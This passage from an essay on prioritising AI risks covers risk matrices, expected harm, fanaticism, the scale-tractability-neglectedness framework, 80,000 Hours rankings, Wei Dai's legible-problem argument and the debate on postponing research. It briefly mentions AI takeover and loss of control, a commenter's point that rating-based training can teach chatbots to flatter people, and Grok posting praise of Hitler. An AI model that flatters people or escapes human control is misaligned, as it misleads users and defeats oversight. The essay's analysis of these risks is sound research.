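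Cox also showed that matrices can do worse than chance when severe risks tend to be unlikely and mild ones common. For example, a two-by-two grid might split each axis at 0.5 and be used to rate risks whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a medium rating because its likelihood is high, but its expected harm is only 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium risk in this set has a lower expected harm than every low one, so tossing a coin would give a better ranking. Lists of AI risks often have this pattern, with everyday fraud at one end and takeovers that may never happen at the other.

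A risk matrix can also underrate harms that are small but frequent. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the matrix separates them by the size of each spill and rates the weekly leak higher. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A matrix could similarly underrate an AI-enabled fraud that takes a little money from each of many thousands of people.

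Scoring the likelihood and severity bands from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores is not a reliable way to combine them. Krisper objects that these scores only rank the bands, so their product has no clear meaning. Which risk looks worse can also depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst score. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, notes in its summary of a review of 30 oil-industry papers that both conventions are in use. Suppose 1 is the best score, and one risk scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity while another scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so the second risk looks worse. If 1 is the worst score, the first risk scores 1 and 5 and the second scores 4 and 3. The products become 5 and 12, and because a lower product is now worse, the first risk looks worse.

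### The case for keeping them

Cox calls for caution, while Krisper would abandon matrices. The Ministry of Defence still recommends them for a rough sift early in a project, when a team has a long list of possible accidents and must choose which to study properly. Later, a matrix can show how senior the manager signing off each risk should be. The Ministry adds that a matrix should never be the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. This is a fair defence, as long as the sift doesn't discard anything important. A sift using the grid above would discard the virus, so every risk in the highest severity band should go forward for closer study, whatever its rating.

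Lack of data is another reason to use bands. Vei and colleagues, who prefer ranking AI harms to scoring them, cite research on cyber risk in which ranked categories produced reproducible priorities when numbers were scarce. But a reproducible order can be wrong, and rating a takeover "unlikely" still means estimating its probability, just less precisely.

Supporters also say that matrices are easy to understand. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, using two online experiments with 2,699 people. In one, participants answered questions about hypothetical flood risks, shown in one of three matrix designs or described in a short paragraph. Across the two experiments, matrices were not always better than text. People understood matrices better when the labels rose in proportion to the real quantities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) instead of counting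 from 1 to 5. None of the changes affected participants' preference for reducing a flood's impact over reducing its likelihood.

The Ministry of Defence also warns that experts who know the grid may, consciously or not, bias their estimates to put a risk in a cell that gets less scrutiny. Collecting the estimates before anyone sees the grid would make this harder.

### Better bands, ranges and curves

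One improvement is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one below. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that such logarithmic scales are better at separating hazards of very different sizes. They also give a reason to add scores instead of multiplying them, because:

log(likelihood × severity) = log(likelihood) + log(severity)

If one step up either scale means the same multiple, the sum of the two scores roughly tracks expected harm.

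The UK register has scales of this kind. Each likelihood band is about five times the one below, and so is each band for deaths, up to a top level of more than 1,000. Over the register's five-year period for accidents, the medical failure has a 97 per cent chance of happening at least once and the virus escape a 0.05 per cent chance. Judged on deaths alone, they would score as follows:

| | Likelihood score | Severity score | Sum |
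|---|---|---|---|
| Medical failure | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Virus escape | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Virus escape, with more severity levels | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The virus comes second on the register's own scale because 10 million deaths get the same score as 1,001. If the levels continued, each five times the one before, 10 million deaths would score 10 and the virus would come first. A scale for AI risks therefore needs enough levels to reach extinction. The sums would still exaggerate the gap, since a three-step difference implies a factor of 125 and the true factor is ten.

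The register's grid leaves out AI as a general danger. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, one that weakens a country over years, and assesses such risks separately because a single probability and impact describe them poorly. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials must also show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen sudden emergencies, including cyberattacks.

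Another improvement is to show a range. If the yearly chance of the virus escaping could be from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent, its expected harm is between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. That equals the expected harm of the medical failure at the lowest estimate and exceeds it at all others, so the order is fairly secure even though the estimate is poor. The UK register shows this kind of uncertainty with lines on its charts.

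Weather forecasters have tried to fix the risk matrix itself. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a way to turn matrices into consistent warnings that forecasters can check against events. AI catastrophes, unlike storms, are too rare for such checks, so an analyst would have to test the method on more common harms such as outages and fraud.

Krisper's preferred alternative is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that harm will exceed each level. To build one, analysts estimate a plausible range for each input. A computer then samples values from those ranges thousands of times and records the total harm each time. The earlier power-grid example shows what the curve adds. Over ten years, the AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 people and a separate 1 per cent chance of killing 5,000. Another system might have a 60 per cent chance of a failure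 that kills 100.

| | System with a rare disaster | System with a common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of at least 100 deaths | About 11% | 60% |
| Chance of at least 5,000 deaths | 1% | 0% |

The systems have the same expected harm, but a health service would need to prepare for them differently. Like any model, the curve is of little use if its input ranges are wrong, even with thousands of simulated outcomes.

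### How averages hide catastrophes

In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated dangerous capabilities and false information almost equally severe, with means of 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5. But they thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as one from false information, at 21.5 per cent compared with 12.8 per cent. The true gap may be smaller, because the intervals around the two figures overlap slightly.

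The average hides the gap because a catastrophe is only one point worse than a "severe" harm on the five-point scale. The two risks differ by 8.7 percentage points in their probability of catastrophe, and moving that much probability from catastrophic to severe lowers the mean by less than 0.09. The difference in expected deaths could be much larger. Suppose that each severe outcome killed 10,000 people and each catastrophe killed 10 million. Catastrophes alone would then account for 2.15 million expected deaths from dangerous capabilities and 1.28 million from false information, and severe outcomes would add at most a few thousand to either. The real figures might be further apart or closer together, because a catastrophe in the survey could also be a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

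MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the survey results, plots each risk's expected severity against its likelihood of significant harm, like a matrix without bands. The two axes aren't independent, because experts gave a probability to each level of severity and the expected severity therefore already includes likelihood. A higher chance of catastrophe tends to raise a risk on both axes, so multiplying the two values would count that chance twice. The probabilities for each of the five severity levels, which MIT also displays, are a better basis for sorting.

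### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected harm is most controversial when a very small probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes joining the advisory panel of an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He is unsure how worried to be about extinction, but writes that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

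The calculation is right if 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 5 to 4.9 per cent, because 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. If it meant a relative reduction of 0.1 per cent in a 5 per cent risk, the answer would be 410,000.

Gowers counts only people alive today. Including future generations makes the result much larger, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is based on humanity lasting a billion years. If humanity instead faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction from other causes every century, it would last another 100 centuries on average. With a billion people in each century, that makes 100 billion lives.

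| Lives that count | Number at stake | Value of a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million lives |
| Future people, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 100 billion | 100 million lives |
| Future people, over a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion lives |

The last two rows also rest on the assumption that failing to create a future person is as bad as losing an existing one. Many people reject this because they think morality is about making people's lives go well, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. Others reply that a choice that leaves future people in misery is clearly bad even though those people don't exist yet, so future lives must count for something. That reply shows that future suffering matters, but it doesn't settle whether the absence of happy lives is a loss.

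With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, almost any speculative risk can outrank much more likely harms. A one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would be worth 10,000 lives, as many as the medical failure would kill in a century. A campaigner for nearly any cause could think of some way it might have that small a chance of preventing extinction.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, illustrates the problem. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises to use magic to save 10¹⁵ lives in return. The passer-by thinks the promise has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. But 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² is 1,000 expected lives, so handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If the passer-by still refuses, the stranger can promise more lives. Philosophers use the word fanaticism for the view that it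 is worth giving up any certain good for a large enough prize, however unlikely the prize is.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it gives strange results when many people contribute to one outcome. If 10,000 mathematicians together cut extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each would reduce it by one in ten million on average. That is below the threshold, even though together they would save 8.2 million expected lives. An analyst could also get a serious risk ignored by dividing it into enough unlikely scenarios.

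Another reply is to put a limit on value, so that each additional life counts for less once the numbers are huge. No promise could then be large enough to outweigh every ordinary good. But near the limit, saving another billion people would hardly matter, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks those people's lives are worth as much as anyone else's.

A third response is to question the probabilities. The stranger offers no evidence, so a promise of 10¹⁵ lives should be less believable than a promise of 1,000, and raising the offer need not raise its expected value. For many speculative risks, an action might also be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it. A ban on some line of AI research could stop a dangerous discovery or delay the safeguard against it. Unless someone has evidence that one is more likely, the two possibilities roughly cancel out. This response seems the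 most useful for sorting risks, because it involves looking for a mechanism and evidence instead of excluding every small probability. There could still be good evidence for a tiny chance of an astronomical loss.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives also have odd consequences. Most people would give up a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand people for a 49.5 per cent chance of saving ten thousand. They would make a similar trade again, each time reducing the probability by 1 per cent of its current value and multiplying the number of lives by ten. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in a billion. Someone who rejects that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades, even though each looks worth making. Refusing one may be reasonable, but nobody has found an obvious place to stop.

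The size of AI extinction risk rarely depends on this dispute. At a probability of 1 per cent, extinction would mean 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is large even without counting future people. People routinely insure their homes against less likely losses. The dispute matters more when a single project would change the probability by only a tiny amount, but that concerns the value of extra work rather than the size of the risk.

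### Choosing a rule

Expected harm is the best rule for harms that happen often and leave good records, such as fraud or medical errors. An insurer or health service can check its estimates against each year's losses, and the average is close to what it will have to pay.

Sizing risks by severity alone works well for deciding what to prepare for. A hospital needs a plan for a week without computers whether the chance of one is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. It also works well for legal duties to report or prepare for catastrophes, because a company can't escape those duties by producing a conveniently low probability. The scenario still has to be plausible, and the people who choose it should explain why they left out worse ones.

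A matrix with logarithmic bands and enough levels at the top is suitable for a first meeting about a long list of risks, but its ratings shouldn't determine budgets.

A government or funder that wants one label for every AI risk could class risks by expected harm over a decade, counting only people alive now. It could separately mark any risk with at least a one-in-10,000 chance of killing more than a million people in that time. The virus escape would be medium, with about 10,000 expected deaths over the decade, but it would also be marked because it has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Readers who give weight to future generations could then apply their own figure for the lives at stake in the marked risks. The threshold for the mark is arbitrary, and separate strains of the virus could each fall below it, so the analyst should apply it to the virus as a whole.

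## Moving from size to priority

Priority depends on marginal value, which is how much harm the next unit of money or work would prevent. A risk's size is only one factor in that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control of advanced AI carries 10,000 units of expected harm and AI-enabled fraud carries 500. Spending $10 million would reduce the harm from loss of control by 0.01 per cent, or 1 unit, or the harm from fraud by 1 per cent, or 5 units. A funder with $10 million would therefore prevent five times as much harm by spending it on fraud, even though loss of control is the larger risk by a factor of 20.

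### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to estimate marginal value is to break it into scale, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving created this framework, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines scale as how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money or work the problem already receives.

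*Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes the factors out as fractions:

scale = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When an analyst multiplies them, the percentages cancel:

scale × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra person or dollar

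The funder's choice fits this formula if loss of control already receives $1 billion and fraud $100 million:

| | Loss of control | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: harm removed by solving 1% | 100 units | 5 units |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling spending | 1% | 10% |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.01% | 1% |
| Harm prevented | 1 unit | 5 units |

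Fraud is ten times more tractable and ten times more neglected, so the same money removes a hundred times as large a share of it. This assumes that a small increase in spending achieves a proportional part of what doubling spending would.

### How large the gap in size must be

The larger risk should get the money if the ratio between the two risks' sizes is greater than the ratio between the shares the money would remove. Here the money would remove a share of fraud 100 times as large as the share it would remove of loss of control, so loss of control would have to exceed 50,000 units (100 × 500) to come first. Its actual size is 10,000 units, so it would come first if $10 million could remove more than 0.05 per cent of it.

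Real differences in size can be far greater than 20 to one. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction means about 82 million expected deaths, while the laboratory virus in the earlier example would cause about 10,000 over a decade. To do as much good as the same sum spent on extinction risk, money spent on the virus would have to remove a share of its risk more than 8,000 times as large. If two risks fall just either side of a cut-off, though, a small difference in tractability would decide which should get priority. The labels "medium" and "large" don't distinguish these cases, so a funder needs the estimates behind them.

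80,000 Hours scores each of three factors on a logarithmic scale, in which two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold, and regards a gap of three points or less as a close call. By that standard, fraud's fivefold advantage, worth about 1.4 points, is a close call. The scores also suggest that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but the organisation thinks errors and unexpected benefits make the true differences smaller.

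### Where 80,000 Hours places AI problems

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* ranks three problems almost equally at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change rank lower. The organisation also thinks the right person might do even more good by pioneering work on an emerging issue, such as gradual disempowerment or the moral status of digital minds.

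The leading problems are priorities for different reasons. 80,000 Hours considers loss of control perhaps the greatest risk, but accepts that progress on it is hard to measure and that people disagree radically about what to do. It considers pandemics unusually solvable, because governments could monitor waste water for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. Concentration of power is the most neglected, with only tens of people working on it directly, compared with about 1,000 researching how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to limit the damage if they don't.

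If "tens" means 50, concentration of power is 20 times as neglected as loss of control. If the two are equally tractable, concentration of power could be a twentieth of the size and still be as good a choice for the next researcher. 80,000 Hours reasoned similarly when it added the problem to its list in June 2025 (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It was unsure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs would be, but thought their neglect might make them even more important for people to consider than an AI takeover. It also accepted that the problem might look less pressing after more study, or add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

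80,000 Hours now ranks problems mostly by judgement. Its 2016 scores implied that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It has since stopped publishing such scores. In a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, its website director explained that the calculations weren't really driving the staff's views and suggested a misleading precision. The director said the organisation instead combined its previous ranking with surveys of staff and outside advisers, without a formula. 80,000 Hours still thinks work on AI risks could plausibly do 100 times as much good as work on global health.

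The order also depends on values and on forecasts of AI progress. In the notes to its current list, 80,000 Hours says that AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top for someone who cared only about people alive today and expected transformative AI by 2030. Someone who also rejected that forecast, the focus on catastrophes and the willingness to back uncertain projects might put global health first.

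Since April 2025 the organisation has focused on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks. It no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its comparisons with them will increasingly rely on old research. Its main list also has no entry for fraud or biased hiring. The list is therefore more useful for choosing among very large risks than for deciding whether to fund work on a medium one instead.

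### How far to trust the three factors

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because it requires predicting what work will achieve. If the funder's $10 million would remove 0.1 per cent of the loss-of-control risk, ten times the original guess, it would prevent 10 units of harm, more than spending on fraud would.

Tractability can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Scared Straight, a US programme that showed young offenders what prison was like. Participants later committed more crimes than similar young people who hadn't taken part, and one estimate put the social harm at more than $200 per dollar spent.

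80,000 Hours recommends looking for methods with rigorous evidence, or for promising ones that someone could test cheaply. Where neither exists, it relies on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. It gives a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction, so that research with uncertain results can still compete. This is reasonable, but the estimates will differ in quality, because a bank can test a fraud warning on some of its customers and measure the losses, while nobody can run a trial on AI takeovers. A funder comparing the two problems should use a range for the less certain estimate. If the money might remove between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the loss-of-control risk, it would prevent between 0.1 and 10 units, and the funder can't tell from the data which problem should come first.

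*Against neglectedness* objects to the formula itself, arguing that the percentages cancel and the three factors together are just another way of writing "good done per dollar". Tractability is also undefined for a problem that nobody works on, since any effort would be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours' framework avoids dividing by zero by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

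The cancelling is harmless if the separate factors are easier to estimate than the whole. Otherwise, a funder can skip them and estimate directly what share of the risk $10 million would remove. The main danger is counting neglectedness twice. The estimate that $10 million removes 1 per cent of fraud already reflects how little others spend. An analyst who then multiplied by ten because fraud is neglected would turn 5 units into 50.

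The factors are also not independent, since people may neglect a problem because it is hard. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health, but very few institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think they would fail. Neglect is a better sign that a problem deserves priority when people neglect it for a bad reason, such as the victims having no vote or money. Counting the people who work on a problem can also miss indirect effort. For example, a bank's security team reduces AI-enabled fraud even if nobody on it has "AI" in their job title.

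The framework usually assumes diminishing returns, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. The same extra work would then achieve about a tenth as much on a problem that already has ten times the resources. *Against neglectedness* replies that early work may be needed to find the good opportunities, and that some projects, such as a vaccine, are worth little until they are finished.

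Suppose a $50 million system for monitoring AI agents would remove 1 per cent of the loss-of-control risk, or 100 units, but only once complete. The first $10 million would prevent no harm by itself, so a funder who looked only at that payment would choose the work on fraud instead. But the finished system would prevent 20 units for every $10 million, four times as much as the work on fraud. The funder should therefore judge the whole project, allowing for the chance that nobody pays the remaining $40 million.

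80,000 Hours expects returns to fall across broad problems, but accepts that they can rise inside organisations and perhaps in fields with fewer than 100 people. Only tens of people work on concentration of power, so returns may be rising there, but its twentyfold advantage in neglectedness assumes that they fall. In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, an 80,000 Hours staff member replied to a reader that related criticisms probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order.

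### Problems that leaders cannot see

The calculations so far treat solving any part of a problem as a gain. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that solving some well-known problems could increase existential risk. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well allow the release anyway.

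Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay powerful AI, which then arrives sooner and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Researchers and funders are also more likely to neglect illegible problems.

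In the comments, Dai's example of a legible problem is a model that would help terrorists build biological weapons on request, which most AI companies already take seriously before release. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because readers tend to dismiss them. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists several candidates, including extreme risks from interaction between humans and AI. One commenter on the original post suggested gradual disempowerment. Another replied that some people find that danger obvious, while others think it disappears once AI systems are under control, so a problem can be legible to one group and not to another.

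The argument depends heavily on whether leaders would really wait. Suppose that a model has a legible problem that would cause 100 units of harm if the company released it unsolved. A safety team can solve the problem a year sooner than anyone else would. If the company would have waited, researchers lose a year in which they would have removed 20 units of harm from illegible problems. If it would have released the model regardless, the team prevents the full 100 units. With p as the chance that the company would have gone ahead regardless:

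value of the team's work = 100p − 20(1 − p)

The work does 20 units of harm if the company was certain to wait. It breaks even if there was a one in six chance that the company would have released anyway, and prevents 40 units of harm on balance if that chance was one in two.

Several commenters thought leaders would not wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's model Grok produced posts praising Hitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. That reply keeps the argument valid, but the argument covers few problems if companies rarely wait.

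Other commenters questioned whether illegible problems are the better use of effort. One argued that more legible problems tend to be more tractable, because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments and test solutions. Another noted that legibility is a matter of degree, so working on a partly understood problem may be a good way to make leaders notice it. Dai mentions a similar argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that work on today's models may build the skills needed for harder problems later. Another concern was that some problems are neglected for good reason, and working on them would waste scarce talent.

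One commenter was more worried that work on legible problems makes illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on human ratings. This can make a chatbot more helpful but also teach it to flatter people instead of telling them the truth.

Dai's argument is strongest where a known problem blocks a release, as it can under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It is much weaker for fraud that criminals commit with models already in use, since there is no release left to delay. Before lowering the priority of a large risk on these grounds, a funder should look for evidence that someone is holding back a system because of that risk. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* also suggests persuading decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist. They would then have a reason for caution even after solving every problem on their list.

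### Why priorities differ between actors

A regulator, a developer and a single researcher can agree on the size of every risk and still be right to choose different problems. The table shows how much of each risk they might remove with a year of spare effort, again with invented numbers:

| Risk | Size | Regulator | Developer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10,000 units | 0.01%, or 1 unit | 0.1%, or 10 units | 0.001%, or 0.1 units |
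| AI-enabled cyberattacks | 2,000 units | 0.1%, or 2 units | 0.2%, or 4 units | 0.01%, or 0.2 units |
| AI-enabled fraud | 500 units | 1%, or 5 units | 0.5%, or 2.5 units | 0.01%, or 0.05 units |

This regulator supervises banks and can make all of them delay suspicious payments, so it should prioritize fraud. A regulator that could block model releases might do the most good by working on loss of control instead. The developer should prioritize loss of control, because it can change how it trains and monitors its own models. The researcher specializes in security and should work on cyberattacks.

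For individuals, skill and motivation can matter more than the ranking of problems. 80,000 Hours thinks a person might have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, and it would prefer an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem to a mediocre one on a top problem. *Against neglectedness* goes further and recommends comparing combinations of person and problem, because a few people doing unusual things often make most of the progress.

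The best way to divide money between risks also depends on the size of the budget. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does more good against fraud than against loss of control until spending on fraud has grown fivefold, from $100 million to $500 million. A foundation with $10 million can therefore spend it all on reducing fraud. A government with an extra $1 billion should spend about $600 million on fraud and $400 million on loss of control, at which point another dollar would do equal good in either area.

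Small funders can collectively put too much money into one risk. If 50 foundations each gave $10 million to fraud, total spending would reach $600 million, and the last ten would have done more good by funding work on loss of control. To avoid this, funders need to know one another's plans. In what 80,000 Hours calls the portfolio approach, a group works out how it should divide its people among problems, and each member looks for the gap they are best placed to fill. Some members might explore a new problem to find out whether others should follow.

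These differences justify different choices only if everyone counts the same harms. A developer that counted only its own losses might ignore fraud against strangers, even if preventing it would cost little. The gap the Delphi experts saw between exposure and responsibility makes this a real concern. A regulator should therefore ask developers how much harm to the public each safety project would prevent, and check the answers against independent estimates.

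## Deciding what to do first

A funder that has divided its money between risks still has to decide which projects to start first. The order matters because projects compete for the same specialists, some depend on others, and a few take so long that a late start makes them useless.

### Five rules and their best cases

The most obvious rule is to start with the biggest risk. It works best when that risk would undo progress on everything else. If AI systems permanently took control, earlier successes against fraud or biased hiring would matter little. But the strength of this argument depends on how likely a takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent should expect other work to keep about 40 per cent of its value, because that work still matters if no takeover happens. One project can easily cost more than two and a half times as much as another, which would outweigh that loss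 of value, so a cheaper project on a smaller risk may still be the better one to start with.

Another rule is to deal with risks in the order they are likely to arrive. A plan for controlling the AI systems of the 2050s is useless if a much cruder system with access to nuclear weapons starts a war before then. People also know more about near risks, so they are less likely to prepare for the wrong thing.

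That rule fails when a later risk needs long preparation. For example, a small government team might have two jobs. Building a system for reporting AI incidents takes the team 12 months, and the deadline is month 24. Ordering protective equipment against an engineered pandemic takes only 3 months, but manufacturers then need 33 months to deliver it, and the deadline is month 38.

| Order of work | Reporting system ready (deadline: month 24) | Equipment delivered (deadline: month 38) |
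|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | Month 12 | Month 48 |
| Longest lead time first | Month 15 | Month 36 |

The team can finish both jobs on time if it starts with the one that has the longer lead time. Starting with the earlier deadline would make the equipment ten months late. The team can work this out by counting back from each deadline to the latest possible start, which is month 2 for the equipment order and month 12 for the reporting system. The rule helps most when most of the lead time is waiting, because the team can do other work meanwhile.

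Some decisions deserve early attention because nobody can undo them. For this reason, *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* lists hard-to-reverse actions among the things calm, competent people would want to understand before advanced AI arrives. If a government sets a subsidy badly and corrects it a year later, it might lose 10 units of value. If it lets a company publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and a loss of 10 units a year would total 200 over 20 years. According to the essay, some irreversible actions may still be necessary to prevent other harms. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since someone may steal the model while officials are still studying it.

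The last rule is to begin with small problems as practice, which makes most sense when the same institutions will have to handle the large ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from the most capable AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country could set up a reporting system for fraud, learn which companies fail to report, and have the system working before a major cyberattack.

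Practice is a weaker argument when a project needs every part to succeed. Suppose a safety method requires two results that cost $10 million each to attempt. Researchers have a 90 per cent chance of achieving the easy one and a 20 per cent chance of achieving the hard one, and they stop if the first attempt fails. Their chance of finishing is 18 per cent in either order, but the average cost differs:

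easy part first: $10 million + 0.9 × $10 million = $19 million

hard part first: $10 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $12 million

Starting with the easy part would be equally worthwhile only if the practice raised the chance of solving the hard part from 20 to about 32 per cent. It might, but researchers can also make steady progress on the easy part for years without learning anything about the hard part.

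### Questions that could wait for better research

All five rules take the supply of researchers as given. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that AI will soon increase that supply enormously, so people should put off ("punt") any question they don't have to answer before then. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, posted the essay on 23 February 2026. The title question came from a session that Vaintrob ran with Owen Cotton-Barratt.

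The essay is about AI strategy, meaning research into the decisions people will have to make because of AI and how to make them well. The field already has more open questions than researchers can handle. At some point, AI systems will be able to do much of this research, and more people will pay attention to it. An extra paper written today on a question that matters only after that point may add very little. So the first task is to inform decisions that people must make before then, even if later ones matter more.

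The essay defines this early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. Its rough guess is that this will happen in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It recommends that researchers study how AI is likely to develop in that time, which dangers could arise, what would leave the world well placed afterwards, and which developments people can speed up or slow down. It also recommends work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can devise a good new one.

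The essay names "Big things first" as a rival stance, on which researchers think about the whole future and follow the arguments about what will eventually matter most. It accepts that this stance has its place, but wants more people to start from the presumption that a question about the later period should wait unless there is an active reason to answer it now. The presumption divides fields instead of removing them from the list:

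| Field | Worth studying now | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| Seizures of power | Coups that could happen soon | Coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
| AI welfare | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration | Exactly how companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves |
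| Space | Basic concepts and some scoping | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |

The essay splits safety research in the same way, recommending that researchers first make earlier systems safe enough to trust with harder tasks and postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence. Sorting risks by size would obscure this distinction, because both kinds of work address the same large risk.

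The argument depends on the assumptions that small transformations usually come before the corresponding big ones, so that people get help before they face the hardest questions, and that researchers can tell which questions can wait. To guard against mistakes, the essay recommends a low-effort first answer even to questions that seem safe to postpone. It also makes an exception for problems that may need a long succession of ideas, such as how beings with vastly different abilities could live together well, because a hundred times as many researchers can't always do such work in a hundredth of the time.

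### Ord's reply

The leading reply came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who agreed that later research matters but thought the essay overstated how much. Postponing a topic would make sense if people could be certain that it would receive 100 times as much work in time, but they usually can't be. For example, the breakthrough might happen inside a company that doesn't do this research, or AI might improve more slowly at the kinds of thinking the topic needs.

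Ord's calculation assumes logarithmic returns, so that extra work is worth a hundredth as much when the total is 100 times as large. If *p* is the chance that this flood of work arrives in time, and otherwise nothing much is added, then:

share of value left = (1 − p) + p × 0.01

| Chance of the flood of work | Share of value left |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 51% |
| 90% | About 11% |
| 99% | About 2% |

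At 50 per cent, work on the topic loses only about half its value. A researcher's best topic is often more than twice as good as the next one, so losing half its value might not change the choice. Ord concludes that researchers should consider timing when choosing topics, but should not exclude any topic on timing alone.

The same assumption shows how a whole field could divide its effort. If p is the chance of a later flood, one more researcher adds value in proportion to 1 − p divided by the number already on the topic. Researchers should then be divided in proportion to 1 − p to make that value equal across topics, as with the division of money between risks. For three equally important topics with a 0, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a later flood, 160 researchers would divide into 100, 50 and 10. The topics likely to see a later flood would still get much more than a first answer that takes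 little work.

Ord was unsure how to relax the assumption that AI contributes either nothing or an overwhelming amount. Postponing work is more attractive if AI contributes something in between. If AI doubled the total work on a topic in the half of cases where it was assumed to contribute nothing, extra work today would keep about 25 per cent of its value instead of 51 per cent.

Owen, presumably Cotton-Barratt, defended the essay in a response. He agreed with the mathematics but objected to discounting the whole topic because of uncertainty. He argued that work on a late question is useful mainly if AI help doesn't arrive, so researchers should design the work for that situation and ask how much influence they would have in it. He was unsure of the answer. A world without AI help looks worse, but people in it might have more or less power to improve things, and the best use of effort might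 be to make sure the help comes.

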